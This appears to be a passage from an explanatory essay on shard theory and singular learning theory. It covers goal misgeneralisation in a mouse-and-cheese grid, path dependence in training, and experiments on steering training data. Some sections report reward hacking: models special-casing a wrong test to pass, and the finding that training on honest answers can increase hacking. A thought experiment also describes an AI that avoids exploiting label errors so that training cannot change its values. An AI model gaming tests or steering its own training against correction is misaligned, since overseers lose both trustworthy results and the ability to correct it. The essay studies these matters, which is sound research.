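For the test, they simplified an environment from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which had adapted it from Langosco and colleagues' maze. A mouse moves around a 13×13 grid whose outer squares are walls. The 11×11 area inside has no maze. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time.

The task has two parameters. The mixing parameter α is the probability that the cheese is placed at random rather than in the top left corner. The discount γ lowers the reward for slower routes, since reaching the cheese on step T earns γ^(T−1). With γ = 0.98, a 10-step route earns 0.83 and a 20-step route earns 0.68. The grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate every policy's regret exactly.

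They trained the network with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. At intermediate values of α, the mouse's behaviour stayed stable for long periods, with rapid changes between them. In a typical run, it first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then it took a shortest path to the top left corner, choosing one that passed through the cheese if possible. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

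We can work out how often each policy finds the cheese by counting positions. From an average starting square, any direct route to the corner passes through 10 of the 120 other squares, so a mouse that ignores the cheese runs into randomly placed cheese about 8% of the time. A mouse that picks its route to include the cheese gets it whenever the cheese is no lower and no further right than where the mouse starts, which happens 29% of the time. The last two columns are for α = 0.6.

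| Policy | Finds cheese placed at random | Finds cheese in training | Mean LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 8% | 45% | 28 |
| To the corner, taking cheese on the way | 29% | 58% | 126 |
| Straight to the cheese | 100% | 100% | 329 |

The LLCs are averages from 25 training runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. They vary a lot between runs in the later stages, with standard deviations of about 6, 47 and 85. Regret falls in steps while the LLC rises in steps, which Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". They predicted this pattern, and it matches what Chen and colleagues saw in the polygon network.

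They chose these settings because runs with them most often showed both transitions, and they detected all three stages in 23 of the 25 runs. Other settings gave different sequences. The mouse always skipped the middle stage with γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, going straight from random moves to seeking the cheese, and it sometimes did so with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7. If the cheese is always in the corner (α = 0), the mouse learns only to go to the corner. If the cheese is always in a random place (α = 1), none of the corner stages appear.

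The LLC estimate might just reflect how much reward a policy earns, because the method perturbs the weights and measures how much the regret rises, and a policy that earns more can lose more. With the paper's settings, an LLC of 329 means that the perturbation lowered the final policy's reward by about 0.33 per episode, when a perfect policy earns about 0.86. That is a large drop for a measure meant to describe a solution's immediate surroundings.

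Elliott and colleagues have two good replies. First, the LLC isn't a linear function of regret, because the relationship between the two differs from one transition to the next. Second, the LLC estimate falls gradually during the final stage, when the policy and its regret hardly change. They interpret this as SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The size of the weights can't explain this fall either, because the weights grow steadily throughout training.

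The mouse's behaviour did not change while the LLC fell, so if values are a matter of behaviour, its values did not change either. But shard theorists hold that values are a matter of internal computation, in which case the mouse's values may have changed in a way that no behavioural test on this grid would detect.

### Why the mouse goes to the corner

Shard theorists would say the mouse goes to the corner because reward strengthened a circuit for going there. In training, moves towards the corner usually came before cheese, and the circuit remains active in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues say that a simpler solution "screens" a better one. The corner policy has higher regret than going straight to the cheese, but it is so much simpler that the posterior favours it until there is enough data.

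They think a later policy can use a fundamentally different algorithm from earlier ones, whereas in what they call the standard view, training refines and adds to earlier policies. Shard theory is closer to the standard view, since new shards usually grow out of old ones.

Screening fits the open grid better than the original maze. It requires the training data to penalise the corner policy, and on the grid with α = 0.6 they do, because the mouse misses the cheese in 42% of episodes. For Mini and colleagues' network, the cheese was always in the top right region during training, so the mouse was never penalised for ignoring cheese elsewhere. The free energy formula could still explain why the mouse goes to the corner if policies that go there have a lower LLC than equally good policies that always seek cheese. But the LLC would then be deciding between solutions with the same regret, and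 nobody has measured those LLCs. Elliott and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation as "arguably" an example of screening, and the original maze needs that qualification.

The timing is a problem even on the grid. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the middle policy's regret is 0.37 higher than the final policy's, and its LLC is about 203 lower. With these numbers, the switching rule gives a switch at roughly 4,600 episodes. The experiment used 9,600 episodes for every gradient step, so if each episode counted as one data point, the posterior would favour the final policy before the first step ended. But according to a formula Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs, the mouse took about 990 gradient steps, or 9.5 million episodes, just to reach the middle stage.

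This calculation is rough, because the LLC estimates are noisy and the rule leaves out the smaller terms in the free energy. But those errors would have to be huge to explain a factor of 2,000. More likely, n grows far more slowly during training than the number of episodes. In that case screening could still be correct, but the theory would predict only the order of the stages, not when they happen.

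According to the same fitted formula, a higher α makes the mouse reach the middle stage later. This is surprising because Elliott and colleagues expected the mouse to have more incentive to leave the first stage when the cheese was more often in a random place.

They also extend the screening argument to more worrying cases. A reward model trained on human preferences might learn to prefer longer answers, because this is simpler than recognising good ones. An agent trained in many environments might learn to acquire resources in all of them, because one general habit could be simpler than many specialised policies. Both are plausible, but the grid experiment provides no direct evidence for either, since nobody has compared the LLCs of the policies involved.

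The two explanations can both be true. The corner policy might be simple because it needs only one circuit, and reward might build that circuit. The middle stage on the grid looks like a pair of shards, one that always pulls the agent towards the corner and one that pulls it towards cheese only when the cheese is on the way. Neither group has described it this way, and Elliott and colleagues didn't look for separate circuits.

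Neither study can refute the other, because they differ in almost every respect:

| | Mini and colleagues | Elliott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Mazes with walls | Open grid |
| Cheese in training | Somewhere in the top right 5×5 region | Top left corner, or anywhere with probability α |
| Training method | PPO, a more elaborate policy-gradient method | REINFORCE |
| Object of study | Mainly one finished network | 25 training runs |
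| Cheese when tested | Mostly outside the training region | Placed as in training |
| Main evidence | Behaviour and edits to activations | Regret and LLC |

Editing the finished maze network can reveal pulls toward both the cheese and the corner, but it can't show whether they arose gradually, since nobody tracked them during training. A jump in the local learning coefficient (LLC) on the grid doesn't prove that the new policy replaced the old one, because the network might have kept its corner circuit and added a stronger one for cheese.

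Testing a fully trained mouse on a grid without cheese could help settle that last question. Elliott and colleagues always had cheese on the grid, so they didn't test this. If the mouse wandered aimlessly, the corner policy would probably be gone. If it went to the top left, as the maze mouse goes to the top right, some of the earlier policy would have survived the transition.

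## Whether the order of training matters

Whether the mouse keeps its corner circuit after it learns to seek cheese is a question about path dependence. A trained system is path-dependent if it depends on how training unfolded and not only on the total data. Some readers of shard theory think the most interesting question it raises is how path-dependent reinforcement learning is. That is hard to answer because people use "path-dependent" to mean at least five different things.

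Two copies of a delivery robot could end up with different dispositions for several reasons. They may have trained on different data, trained on the same episodes in a different order, or started from different random weights. Their own choices may have led them to different episodes. Or an early disposition may have locked in, meaning that it survives later training that would otherwise have changed it. A difference in the data alone isn't path dependence in the strict sense, but people often confuse it with the other causes.

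| Source of the difference | Shard theory | The posterior in singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which data the system sees | Matters, through what earns reward | Matters, through the loss |
| Order of the same data | Should matter, by an unstated amount | Cannot matter |
| Random starting weights | Can matter, though similar rewards should build similar shards | There are none, only a prior |
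| Data from the agent's own choices | Matters a great deal | Matters if the choices leave gaps in the data |
| Lock-in of early dispositions | Likely once an agent can avoid experiences | Cannot last if the data keep growing and cover the alternatives |

Neither programme has published such a list, so these entries come from applying each theory's definitions. The entry on random starts follows from shard theory's account of people, in which the cortex starts out close to random but nearly everyone comes to care about their friends.

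### Why order drops out of a posterior

A Bayesian who has seen n independent examples multiplies the prior by the probability of each one:

posterior at w ∝ prior at w × p(example 1 | w) × p(example 2 | w) × … × p(example n | w)

Here p(example | w) is the probability of that example given the weights w. Multiplying these probabilities in a different order gives the same product, so shuffling the examples doesn't change the posterior.

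The earlier die had a 90% prior probability of being fair. If it is loaded, it shows a six half the time and each of the other five faces a tenth of the time. If we roll a six and then a two, the probability that the die is fair falls to 75% and then rises to 83%. If we roll the two first, the probability rises to 94% and then falls to the same 83%, so the order changes only the intermediate probability.

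The same argument covers the posterior over policies that Elliott and colleagues use, because that posterior depends on an average over all the episodes. But the argument requires the learner to keep track of every hypothesis. A Bayesian who kept only the best guess after each roll would lose information, so the order could matter. Gradient descent similarly keeps only one setting of the weights.

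### Why it stays in gradient descent

Suppose a network with weights w takes one gradient step on batch A and one on batch B, both with step size η. The gradients of the two losses at w are g_A and g_B. The Hessians H_A and H_B are tables of the losses' second derivatives, which show how much each component of the gradient changes as each weight changes.

The step on A moves the weights to w − ηg_A. At this new point, the slope of B's loss is no longer g_B but about g_B − ηH_B g_A. Taking the step on B from there gives

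A first: w − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A

The same reasoning with the batches swapped gives

B first: w − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

Subtracting the second result from the first leaves

difference ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The formula is exact when both losses are quadratic. Otherwise it leaves out terms of order η³ and smaller.

We can check the formula on the one-weight network whose loss on its first example was (2w − 6)². Add a second example with input 1 and correct output 1, so that its loss is (w − 1)². With w = 1 and η = 0.05, a step on the first example moves w to 1.8, and a step on the second moves it back to 1.72. In the other order, the first step leaves w at 1, because the second example's loss is already zero there, and the next step moves w to 1.8. The difference between the two results is 1.72 − 1.8 = −0.08. In the formula, g_A is −16, g_B is 0, H_A is 8 and H_B is 2, which gives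 the same value, 0.0025 × (2 × −16) = −0.08.

In this example the effect of order soon disappears. If training keeps alternating between the two examples, each pair of steps shrinks the gap by almost half, and after ten pairs it is below 0.0002. Order has a lasting effect only if the loss has several valleys, or flat directions along which training doesn't bring the weights back together. The loss of a large network has both. Swapping one pair of examples still changes very little, because η² is tiny, but reordering a whole training run swaps an enormous number of pairs.

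### When the agent gathers its own data

In reinforcement learning, the order of updates also affects which data exist, because each update changes where the agent goes next. Elliott and colleagues remove this dependence, on average, with importance weights. Let q be the probability of an episode under the policy that collected it, and p its probability under the policy we want to evaluate. The expected value of the weighted regret is

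sum over episodes of q × (p / q) × regret = sum over episodes of p × regret

The q cancels, so the right-hand side is the evaluated policy's expected regret, whichever policy gathered the data. The environment's probabilities also cancel, because they are the same factors in p and q, so computing the weight requires only the two policies' action probabilities.

The cancellation fails if q is zero for an episode that the evaluated policy could produce. In the fork example, going left has a regret of 1 and going right has a regret of 0, so a policy that goes left 10% of the time has a true regret of 0.1. If the policy that collected the data always went right, every recorded regret is 0, so the estimate is also 0.

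Networks normally give every action at least some probability, so in theory this condition nearly always holds. In practice, adequate coverage also requires trying each relevant course of action often enough. Suppose the collecting policy goes left once in 1,000 episodes. A left turn then gets a weight of 0.1/0.001 = 100, and the estimate is right on average. But 100 episodes have a 90% chance of containing no left turn, which gives an estimate of 0, and a single left turn would give an estimate of 1, ten times too high.

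The theorem of Elliott and colleagues also assumes that the episodes are independent of one another for any given sequence of policies used to collect them. This is another gap between the theory and real training, where each policy depends on the episodes before it.

### How an early shard could lock in

Shard theorists expect early shards to affect later ones by influencing what the agent experiences. A shard favours certain actions, which lead to certain situations, and reward can only strengthen what the agent does in those situations. For example, a child who enjoys football spends afternoons on a pitch, where reward strengthens the child's passing and loyalty to a team rather than the habits the child would have picked up in a library.

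An early accident can lock in a worse habit, but only if the agent learns fast compared with how much it explores. Suppose going left at the fork earns a reward of 1 and going right earns 2, and the agent goes left on its first try. With the policy-gradient formula and a step size of 1, the probability of going left rises from 50% to 62%, and the chance that the agent never goes right in the next 10,000 episodes is well under 0.1%. With a step size of 10, the probability of going left jumps to 99.3% and rises a little more with every further left turn, so the chance of never going right in the next 10,000 episodes is about 52%.

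A posterior built from those same left turns would favour going right. The best possible reward is 2, so a left turn has a regret of 1 and counts against going left. The ordinary update uses the reward itself, which is positive, so the same turn counts in favour of going left. The two methods agree on average over many turns in both directions, but not when the agent only goes left. The posterior's preference for going right is based on no evidence about that path, which would have had an estimated regret of 0 even if it ended in a pit.

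The success of Turner's plan for training an AI to value diamonds could depend on lock-in. The people or programs that label the AI's successes will make mistakes, so an AI that pursues good labels will earn slightly more reward than one that pursues diamonds. Readers discussing the proposal described two sequences of events.

1. The AI acquires a diamond-shard and then learns how the labelling works, including its mistakes. It exploits them. The extra reward builds a shard for getting good labels, which eventually overpowers the diamond-shard.
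2. The AI acquires a diamond-shard and comes to want to keep valuing diamonds before it learns how the labelling works. When it does learn, it foresees that exploiting the mistakes would strengthen a rival shard, so it leaves them alone and goes on valuing diamonds.

The labelling mistakes are the same in both sequences. The outcome depends on whether the AI learns to protect its values before or after it understands the labels.

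One objection to the second sequence is that controlling one's own training is a very advanced skill that reward barely encourages, while modelling the labelling process is simpler and directly rewarded. If so, the AI would find the labelling mistakes before it learned to control its training. Defenders reply that an AI that learns by prediction has reason to model its own impulses and can read about addiction in the same text that taught it about diamonds, whereas it would have far fewer clues about the labelling. They add that protecting the diamond-shard may not take much sophistication, since the AI only has to keep pursuing diamonds.

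The simpler reply is more convincing, but it works only against mistakes that the AI would have to seek out. If the AI often earns a reward by accident for walking up to something that isn't a diamond, training will strengthen whatever led it there, regardless of what the AI wants.

For comparison, suppose the mistakes give the label-seeking policy an advantage of 0.001 per episode, and its LLC is higher by 100. By the switching rule, the posterior would favour the diamond-seeking policy until about 1.4 million episodes and the label-seeking one after that, whatever order the AI had learned things in. But this assumes that the data include the mistakes. An AI that avoids them keeps them out of its data, and importance weighting can't fill that gap.

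### Replacement, and posteriors that inherit a path

Elliott and colleagues hold that a later policy can run on a fundamentally different algorithm, which is close to the opposite of lock-in. If training favors a simple policy only while data are scarce, early dispositions persist because of that scarcity and not because the agent defends them, so more training should remove them.

Their LLC measurements are weaker support for this than they appear to be, because they come from a local posterior:

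local posterior at w ∝ exp(−nβ · G_n(w) − ‖w − w*‖² / 2σ²)

Here w* is the setting that training reached, ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from it, β controls how strongly regret counts, and σ controls how far from w* the sampler can move. With σ = 0.1, the distance term divides the weight of a setting at distance 1 by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so a better solution elsewhere in the weight space would have almost no effect.

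This gives defenders of singular learning theory a good reply to the objection that real training depends on order. The training path determines w*, and the theory describes the region around w*, so the local posterior depends on the history of training only through that point. But the proof that order drops out applies to the full posterior, so it no longer covers a particular trained network. And an LLC measured at w* can't show whether training on the same data in another order would have led to a different point.

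### Comparing SGD with posterior sampling

The full posterior could still be a good guide to where SGD usually ends up. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tested this by estimating, for each function that fits a training set perfectly, the probability that SGD finds it and its probability under the Bayesian posterior. The paper treated two networks as computing the same function if they classified every example in a test set the same way.

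The posterior probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and a tiny fraction of functions, which were simple and generalised well, had most of the total probability. SGD mostly found these same functions, and even among them, its probability of finding a function correlated strongly with that function's posterior probability. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), found similar agreement using an approximation to the posterior, along with possible signs that SGD sometimes diverges from it.

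This is the best evidence that SGD behaves roughly like a Bayesian learner, and it suggests that training order is less likely to have a large effect on ordinary image classifiers. Levine also cites a derivation of SGD and many other training methods as approximations to a single Bayesian update rule. But the comparison has two limits that matter for values. It is about probabilities, so even with a perfect match, each trained network would still be one random draw. It also can't distinguish networks that agree on the test set, as the two bin robots would if the test set were drawn from their training episodes.

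### Same features, different encodings

In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) compared networks that reached similar final losses by different routes. They kept the data, architecture and regularisation fixed and multiplied the starting weights by a constant. Large starting weights led to grokking, where the network generalises only after a long delay, while small ones led to steady learning without that delay.

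One task was to classify 16×16 grids of up and down "spins" from a model of magnetism as ordered or disordered, with 300 training grids. The other was addition on a clock face with 113 hours, with 70% of all sums as training data. On the spin task, both the networks that grokked and those that learned steadily learned to compute the energy of the grid. On the addition task, both kinds built their answers from waves. Each neuron was scored on how far it specialises in a single wave, with a score of about 0.5 for a neuron that uses just one. The average was 0.43 after grokking and 0.53 after steady learning.

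The encodings could still be very different. When a network learned the addition task steadily, with small starting weights and strong pressure to keep weights small, Manning-Coe and colleagues could delete 95% of its weights and lose only 5% of its accuracy. Grokked networks were much less compressible. This difference doesn't seem to be general, because they didn't find it on the spin task, and on the addition task it disappeared when they raised the batch size from 64 to 200. Manning-Coe's talk *Same features, different encodings* presents the work as a study of path dependence and adds a third task, recognising handwritten digits, where the two routes again led to the same features.

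Whether these networks are path-dependent therefore depends on whether one compares their answers and main features, which are alike, or their weights, which differ. Shard theory's definition doesn't settle whether such a difference in encoding is a difference in values. The result is also awkward for singular learning theory, because the networks' compressibility, the most obvious trace of the training path, had no relationship with their LLC in this experiment.

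### Order in language models

Changing only the order of the training text usually has modest effects on what a language model can do. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested several orderings on models with 14 million to 410 million weights. Ordering the text by the variety of its verbs raised accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, but did not help the largest model. Ordering it by the age at which children learn the words had no consistent effect, and ordering it by word frequency made some skills worse.

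Refusal of harmful requests seems to be more sensitive to the order of training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports results for a model with 8 billion weights that trained on the same four tasks in two orders. Both began with general instructions. The first continued with medical questions, maths and reading comprehension, and the second moved reading comprehension ahead of the other two. With training examples picked at random, harmful requests succeeded 7.8% of the time after the first order and 15.5% after the second. With a method that protects weights important to earlier tasks, the effect reversed, and the rates were 15.5% and 12.8%. With the paper's own way of choosing examples, they were 1.0% and 0.8%, so a good choice of examples can apparently remove most of the effect of order.

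Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained model with a billion weights. They trained each copy on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of a different kind of text, then gave all six the same instruction training. The copies then scored within about one point of each other on refusals and other tests. All six were then trained further on the same pairs of better and worse answers. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copy that had last read ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the one that had last read safety text. The pattern also appeared under reinforcement learning on a maths task.

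To isolate order, Lu and colleagues gave two more copies the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. The safety text protected refusals only when it came last. This is strong evidence that order can leave a difference that behavioural tests miss until more training reveals it. The most recent text had the advantage, not the earliest, so this isn't evidence for lock-in. The effect nearly disappeared when the last batch of text was a very small part of the model's total training.

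Models can even retain a record of the order itself. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) taught a language model facts about 16,000 people under made-up names, in six successive batches. A simple linear test on the model's activations could then distinguish names in the first batch from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names not used to fit the test. After 30 more passes through all six batches mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Gradient descent may have left the distinction in place because it did not increase the loss.

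The forum post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* suggests a more ordinary explanation. The same model's activations also record how well it is predicting, so if it predicts recently learned facts better, the test might be detecting accuracy rather than when the model learned them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked for this and found that neither loss nor confidence fully explained their result. Even if the activations do record when a model learned a name, that doesn't show that the order of training changed its values.

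### The same example at different times

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used singular learning theory to predict when an example should matter most. Suppose the posterior is partway through a transition, with probability π on the old solution and 1 − π on the new one. Giving example i more weight then shifts probability between the two solutions, which changes the expected loss on another example j by an amount of size

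π(1 − π) × (change in i's loss between solutions) × (change in j's loss between solutions)

If the new solution lowers i's loss by 1 and j's by 2, this is 0.5 in the middle of the transition, when π is 50%, and less than 0.1 when π is 5% or 95%. The full influence also includes a part from within each solution. Because that part can differ between the two solutions, an example that helps at one stage may do harm at the next. Lee and colleagues' measure is a kind of susceptibility, which describes how a property of the local posterior responds to a small change in the data.

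The researchers first tested this on a small network that learned the features of eight living things. It learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. The dog example helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered that learning once it was separating mammals from birds. The researchers then retrained the network many times, each time removing the dog for 100 of the 10,000 passes through the data. Removing it around pass 3,000 did the most damage to learning about the cat, and removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most.

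The second test used a language model with 3 million weights. Lee and colleagues quadrupled the loss on repeated patterns in the text during a single 500-step window, which they varied from run to run. Without this increase, the induction heads that copy such patterns formed at around step 7,000. Applying the increase after step 4,000 made them form as early as step 5,000, while applying it in the first 1,500 steps delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming. All the runs had the same starting weights and data order, so only the timing of the increase can explain the differences. The sizes of these effects might be different with another random start.

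These results are a success for singular learning theory but also show its limits. A measure taken from the theory predicted which windows would speed up learning. But in an exact posterior, the extra weight would have much the same final effect in any window, because a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. The experiment therefore shows that SGD depends on order in a way the posterior can't. The result fits well with the shard theorists' claim that a reward's effect depends on what the learner can already compute, though nobody used shard theory to predict the result.

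### Order in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train agents use the term "primacy bias" for something like lock-in. *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* (2025) describes it as the tendency of early experiences to influence an agent too much, so that it adapts poorly to new ones. The agent gathers these early experiences while exploring with a policy that is still bad, and its network overfits to them.

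In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for this bias in reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, the kind used to train reasoning models. They began with a network that recognises handwritten digits, because they could control all its training data. In its initial training, the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for each correct answer, and measured how many test images it got right at least once in k attempts.

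Networks with the initial training got worse on this measure during reinforcement learning, unlike networks that started from random weights. Training on the rare digits helped at first, but the network later forgot the common ones. The more unbalanced the initial training had been, the longer the network took to master the rare digits and the fewer weights changed. In large language models, Nguyen and colleagues found that a model's internal features barely changed during reinforcement learning, and that they could often predict its outputs afterward by extending the original model's slopes in a straight line.

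Two mechanisms could produce this. The first, proposed by shard theorists, is that a network that rarely guesses "7" is rarely rewarded for recognising one. The second is that the network's existing features are slow to change, whatever rewards it receives. The random starts don't separate the two, because an untrained network guesses more evenly and also has no established features. Experimenters could help distinguish them by supplying some correct guesses of "7" themselves and rewarding those, which should solve the problem only if the first mechanism is responsible.

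Early experience can also persist outside the network. Many agents store past experiences in a replay buffer and learn from random samples of it. If an agent adds one experience and draws one at random at each step, an experience stored at step s is drawn about ln(T/s) times on average by step T. After a million steps, that is about seven times for an experience from step 1,000 and about 0.1 times for one from step 900,000. A common remedy for primacy bias is to reset the network's weights from time to time. But *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) found that resets alone were not enough, because older experiences still dominated the samples the agent learned from afterwards.

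Features that change slowly may be easier to correct. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) studied a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Raising its effective learning rate (the size of its steps relative to its weights) could set off grokking at any point in training, even long after the network had fitted its training examples, so its features were never permanently set. Larger steps would help much less with an agent that avoids certain situations, because it would still have no experience of them to learn from.

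## Changing what a model learns by choosing rewards or data

A theory of how training forms dispositions should help developers change them. Developers mostly control which outputs training strengthens and which data the model sees. Turner's view of reward inspired an experiment on cheating in code, and singular learning theory supplied the method for experiments on small transformers. A much larger study of pretraining text came from neither theory, so it is a useful check on both.

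### Honest answers that led to more cheating

When a model cheats on its tasks, people usually suspect that a faulty grader rewarded cheating during training. Turner wondered whether a model could learn to cheat even if the grader never made a mistake. In 2025, Ariana Azarbal and Victor Gillioz, whom he mentored, designed an experiment to test this.

Azarbal and Gillioz used programming problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails the wrong test, so the only way to pass every test is to write in a special case for it, which they counted as a hack. They gave the problems to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing. It hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks using a second language model and checks by hand. This left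 146 examples, each with the model's written reasoning followed by an honest program.

Training on these examples with the instruction still in place made the model hack less. Training on the same examples without the instruction made it hack more than before on new problems of the same kind, even though every training example ended honestly. Azarbal and Gillioz call this second procedure re-contextualisation, because the model learns from its answers in a different context from the one that produced them. It led to nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. That comparison makes the effect of re-contextualisation look slightly larger than it is, because the model trained on hacks still had the instruction in its training prompts and so could have learned to hack only when told to.

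The written reasoning is the likely cause. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. One trace included the idea of adding a condition to get around the incorrect tests, but the model then wrote the correct program.

This could raise the hacking rate. For example, suppose a model hacks half the time when it thinks about the tests and never otherwise.

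| | Thinks about the tests | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, before training | 10% | 5% |
| Prompt that encourages hacking | 60% | 30% |
| Honest answers kept for training | 43% | 0% |
| Plain prompt, if training changes only the thinking | 43% | 21% |
| Plain prompt, if training also stops the hacking | 43% | 0% |

The filter removes the hacks but leaves much of the thinking that leads to them. Whether hacking rises depends on whether training changes the thinking or the hacking itself faster, and with only 146 examples the thinking apparently changed faster. One reader of the experiment predicted that much longer training would reduce hacking again, and the last row suggests that it does.

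The same arithmetic fits the results on other models. Re-contextualised training on GPT-4o-mini's answers raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot before training. In the invented example, if a model already reasoned about the tests 80% of the time, its hacking rate would fall from 40% to 21%. In every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it.

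Models can pick up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it, which is called subliminal learning, but this mostly works between models that share the same starting weights. The effect in these results carried over to other models, so subliminal learning can't explain all of it, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

Turner called the result a win for the idea that "reward reinforces previous computations". He deserves some credit, because thinking about reward this way led him to ask whether perfect feedback could still produce a reward hacker, when few others were asking. He also encouraged work on prompts and reasoning in training. But he says he didn't predict the specific result.

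The main objection is that the experiment tests a weaker claim than Turner's. It shows that what a model writes before its answer affects what it learns, but Turner's original claim was about the hidden computations that cause the writing. As in the example of the robot with the two bins, a gradient step can strengthen a computation other than the one that produced the output.

I think this objection is right, and the experiment's design makes it stronger. Azarbal and Gillioz trained on a fixed set of texts, so what GPT-4o-mini computed under the original instruction could affect the later training only through the text it wrote. Two identical texts would have caused identical updates even if very different computations had produced them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, hidden computations influence training more directly because the update depends on the gradients of the same network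 that acted.

Training on the programs alone, with the reasoning deleted, would show how much of the effect comes from the visible reasoning. Azarbal agreed that this would be informative. If the hacking disappeared, the visible reasoning would be responsible, but if it persisted, it would have to come from something in the honest programs.

### Asking for bad behaviour in order to prevent it

Inoculation prompting is the counterpart of re-contextualisation for training examples that do contain bad behaviour. Developers add an instruction that asks for the behaviour, hoping the model learns to behave badly only when asked. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, report that this can suppress the unwanted trait once the instruction is removed, but only if the instruction's meaning fits the trait. They suggest that a fitting instruction leaves the model less to learn,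 since the model already shows the trait when asked.

The policy-gradient formula gives the same explanation. In the earlier example with two actions, the slope for an action with probability π is 1 − π. If a model hacks 5% of the time under a plain prompt, training it on a hack has a slope of 0.95. If it hacks 80% of the time when the prompt tells it to, the slope is only 0.20, so the same example pushes the model toward hacking about a fifth as strongly.

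A second paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025), adds a simple model of how training in one context carries over to another. In this model, k is the change under a neutral prompt divided by the change under the training prompt, so k = 1 means that the change carries over completely. Suppose the instruction in the training prompt makes the model hack 80% of the time before training, and training on hacks raises that rate to 100%. The rate under the training prompt rises by 20 points, so with k = 0.5 the rate under the neutral prompt rises by 10 points, from 5% to 15%. Without the instruction, training would raise the neutral rate directly, from 5% to 100%.

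This supports shard theory's claim that a learned influence depends on the context in which training strengthened it. It provides little evidence of separate shards, because any network that responds to its prompt could show the effect. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers. They also found side effects. Inoculating a model against answering in Spanish, for example, changed how much it learned to write in capital letters, and they couldn't explain why.

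The instruction may need to be present during the training itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to get the same protection by training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with being aligned because it helps developers find flaws. This did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely. The reason may be that context matters more than background knowledge, or that the model never fully absorbed the documents' content.

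### Working backwards from structure to data

Azarbal and Gillioz chose their change to training by intuition. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet of Timaeus use susceptibilities to try to calculate which change to the data will produce a desired change inside a network.

To define a susceptibility, pick a property φ that has a value at every setting of the weights, such as how much the loss rises when one attention head's weights change. Then average φ over the local posterior around the trained network. The susceptibility χ measures how fast this average changes as one training example gets more weight. Researchers can estimate it without retraining the network, because

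χ = −covariance of φ and (ℓ − L)

ℓ is the loss on that example and L is the average loss on all the data, and both vary across the local posterior. The formula works because extra weight on an example makes settings with a high loss on it less probable. Suppose the local posterior has two equally likely settings. At the first, φ is 0 and ℓ − L is −0.5. At the second, φ is 2 and ℓ − L is 0.5. The covariance is 0.5, so χ is −0.5. Extra weight on the example makes the first setting more probable, so the average of φ falls.

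With several properties and many examples, the susceptibilities form a table, and for small changes

change in the properties = χ × change in the data

Patterning solves this for the data:

change in the data = χ† × desired change in the properties

The symbol χ† stands for the pseudoinverse of the table. There are usually far more examples than properties, so many changes to the data would work, and the pseudoinverse gives the smallest one.

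Suppose a network could learn algorithm A or algorithm B, and there are two kinds of training example. Adding one unit of the first kind raises A's LLC by 3 and B's by 1. Adding one unit of the second raises A's by 1 and B's by 2. To lower A's LLC by 1 and raise B's by 1, the developer would remove 0.6 units of the first kind and add 0.8 units of the second. If the two algorithms fit the data equally well, the posterior then shifts towards A.

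### Speeding up a circuit and choosing an algorithm

Wang and Murfet first used this on a language model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. They measured how susceptible each head was to each token. The second-largest pattern in these measurements linked repeated phrases to the induction heads that copy them. They then trained new models, multiplying the loss on the relevant tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four random starts for each multiplier.

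With a multiplier of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier than usual and copied more strongly. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a multiplier of 4 often had three. Suppressing repeated phrases also altered the heads' responses to numbers and word endings, so the changes weren't perfectly targeted.

Almost any theory would predict that a network learns to copy repeated phrases less well if its training ignores them. It is more interesting that the measurements picked out the right tokens. But they took about 500 times the computation needed to train the model, and a simple search for repeated phrases, which Wang and Murfet didn't test, might have found much the same tokens.

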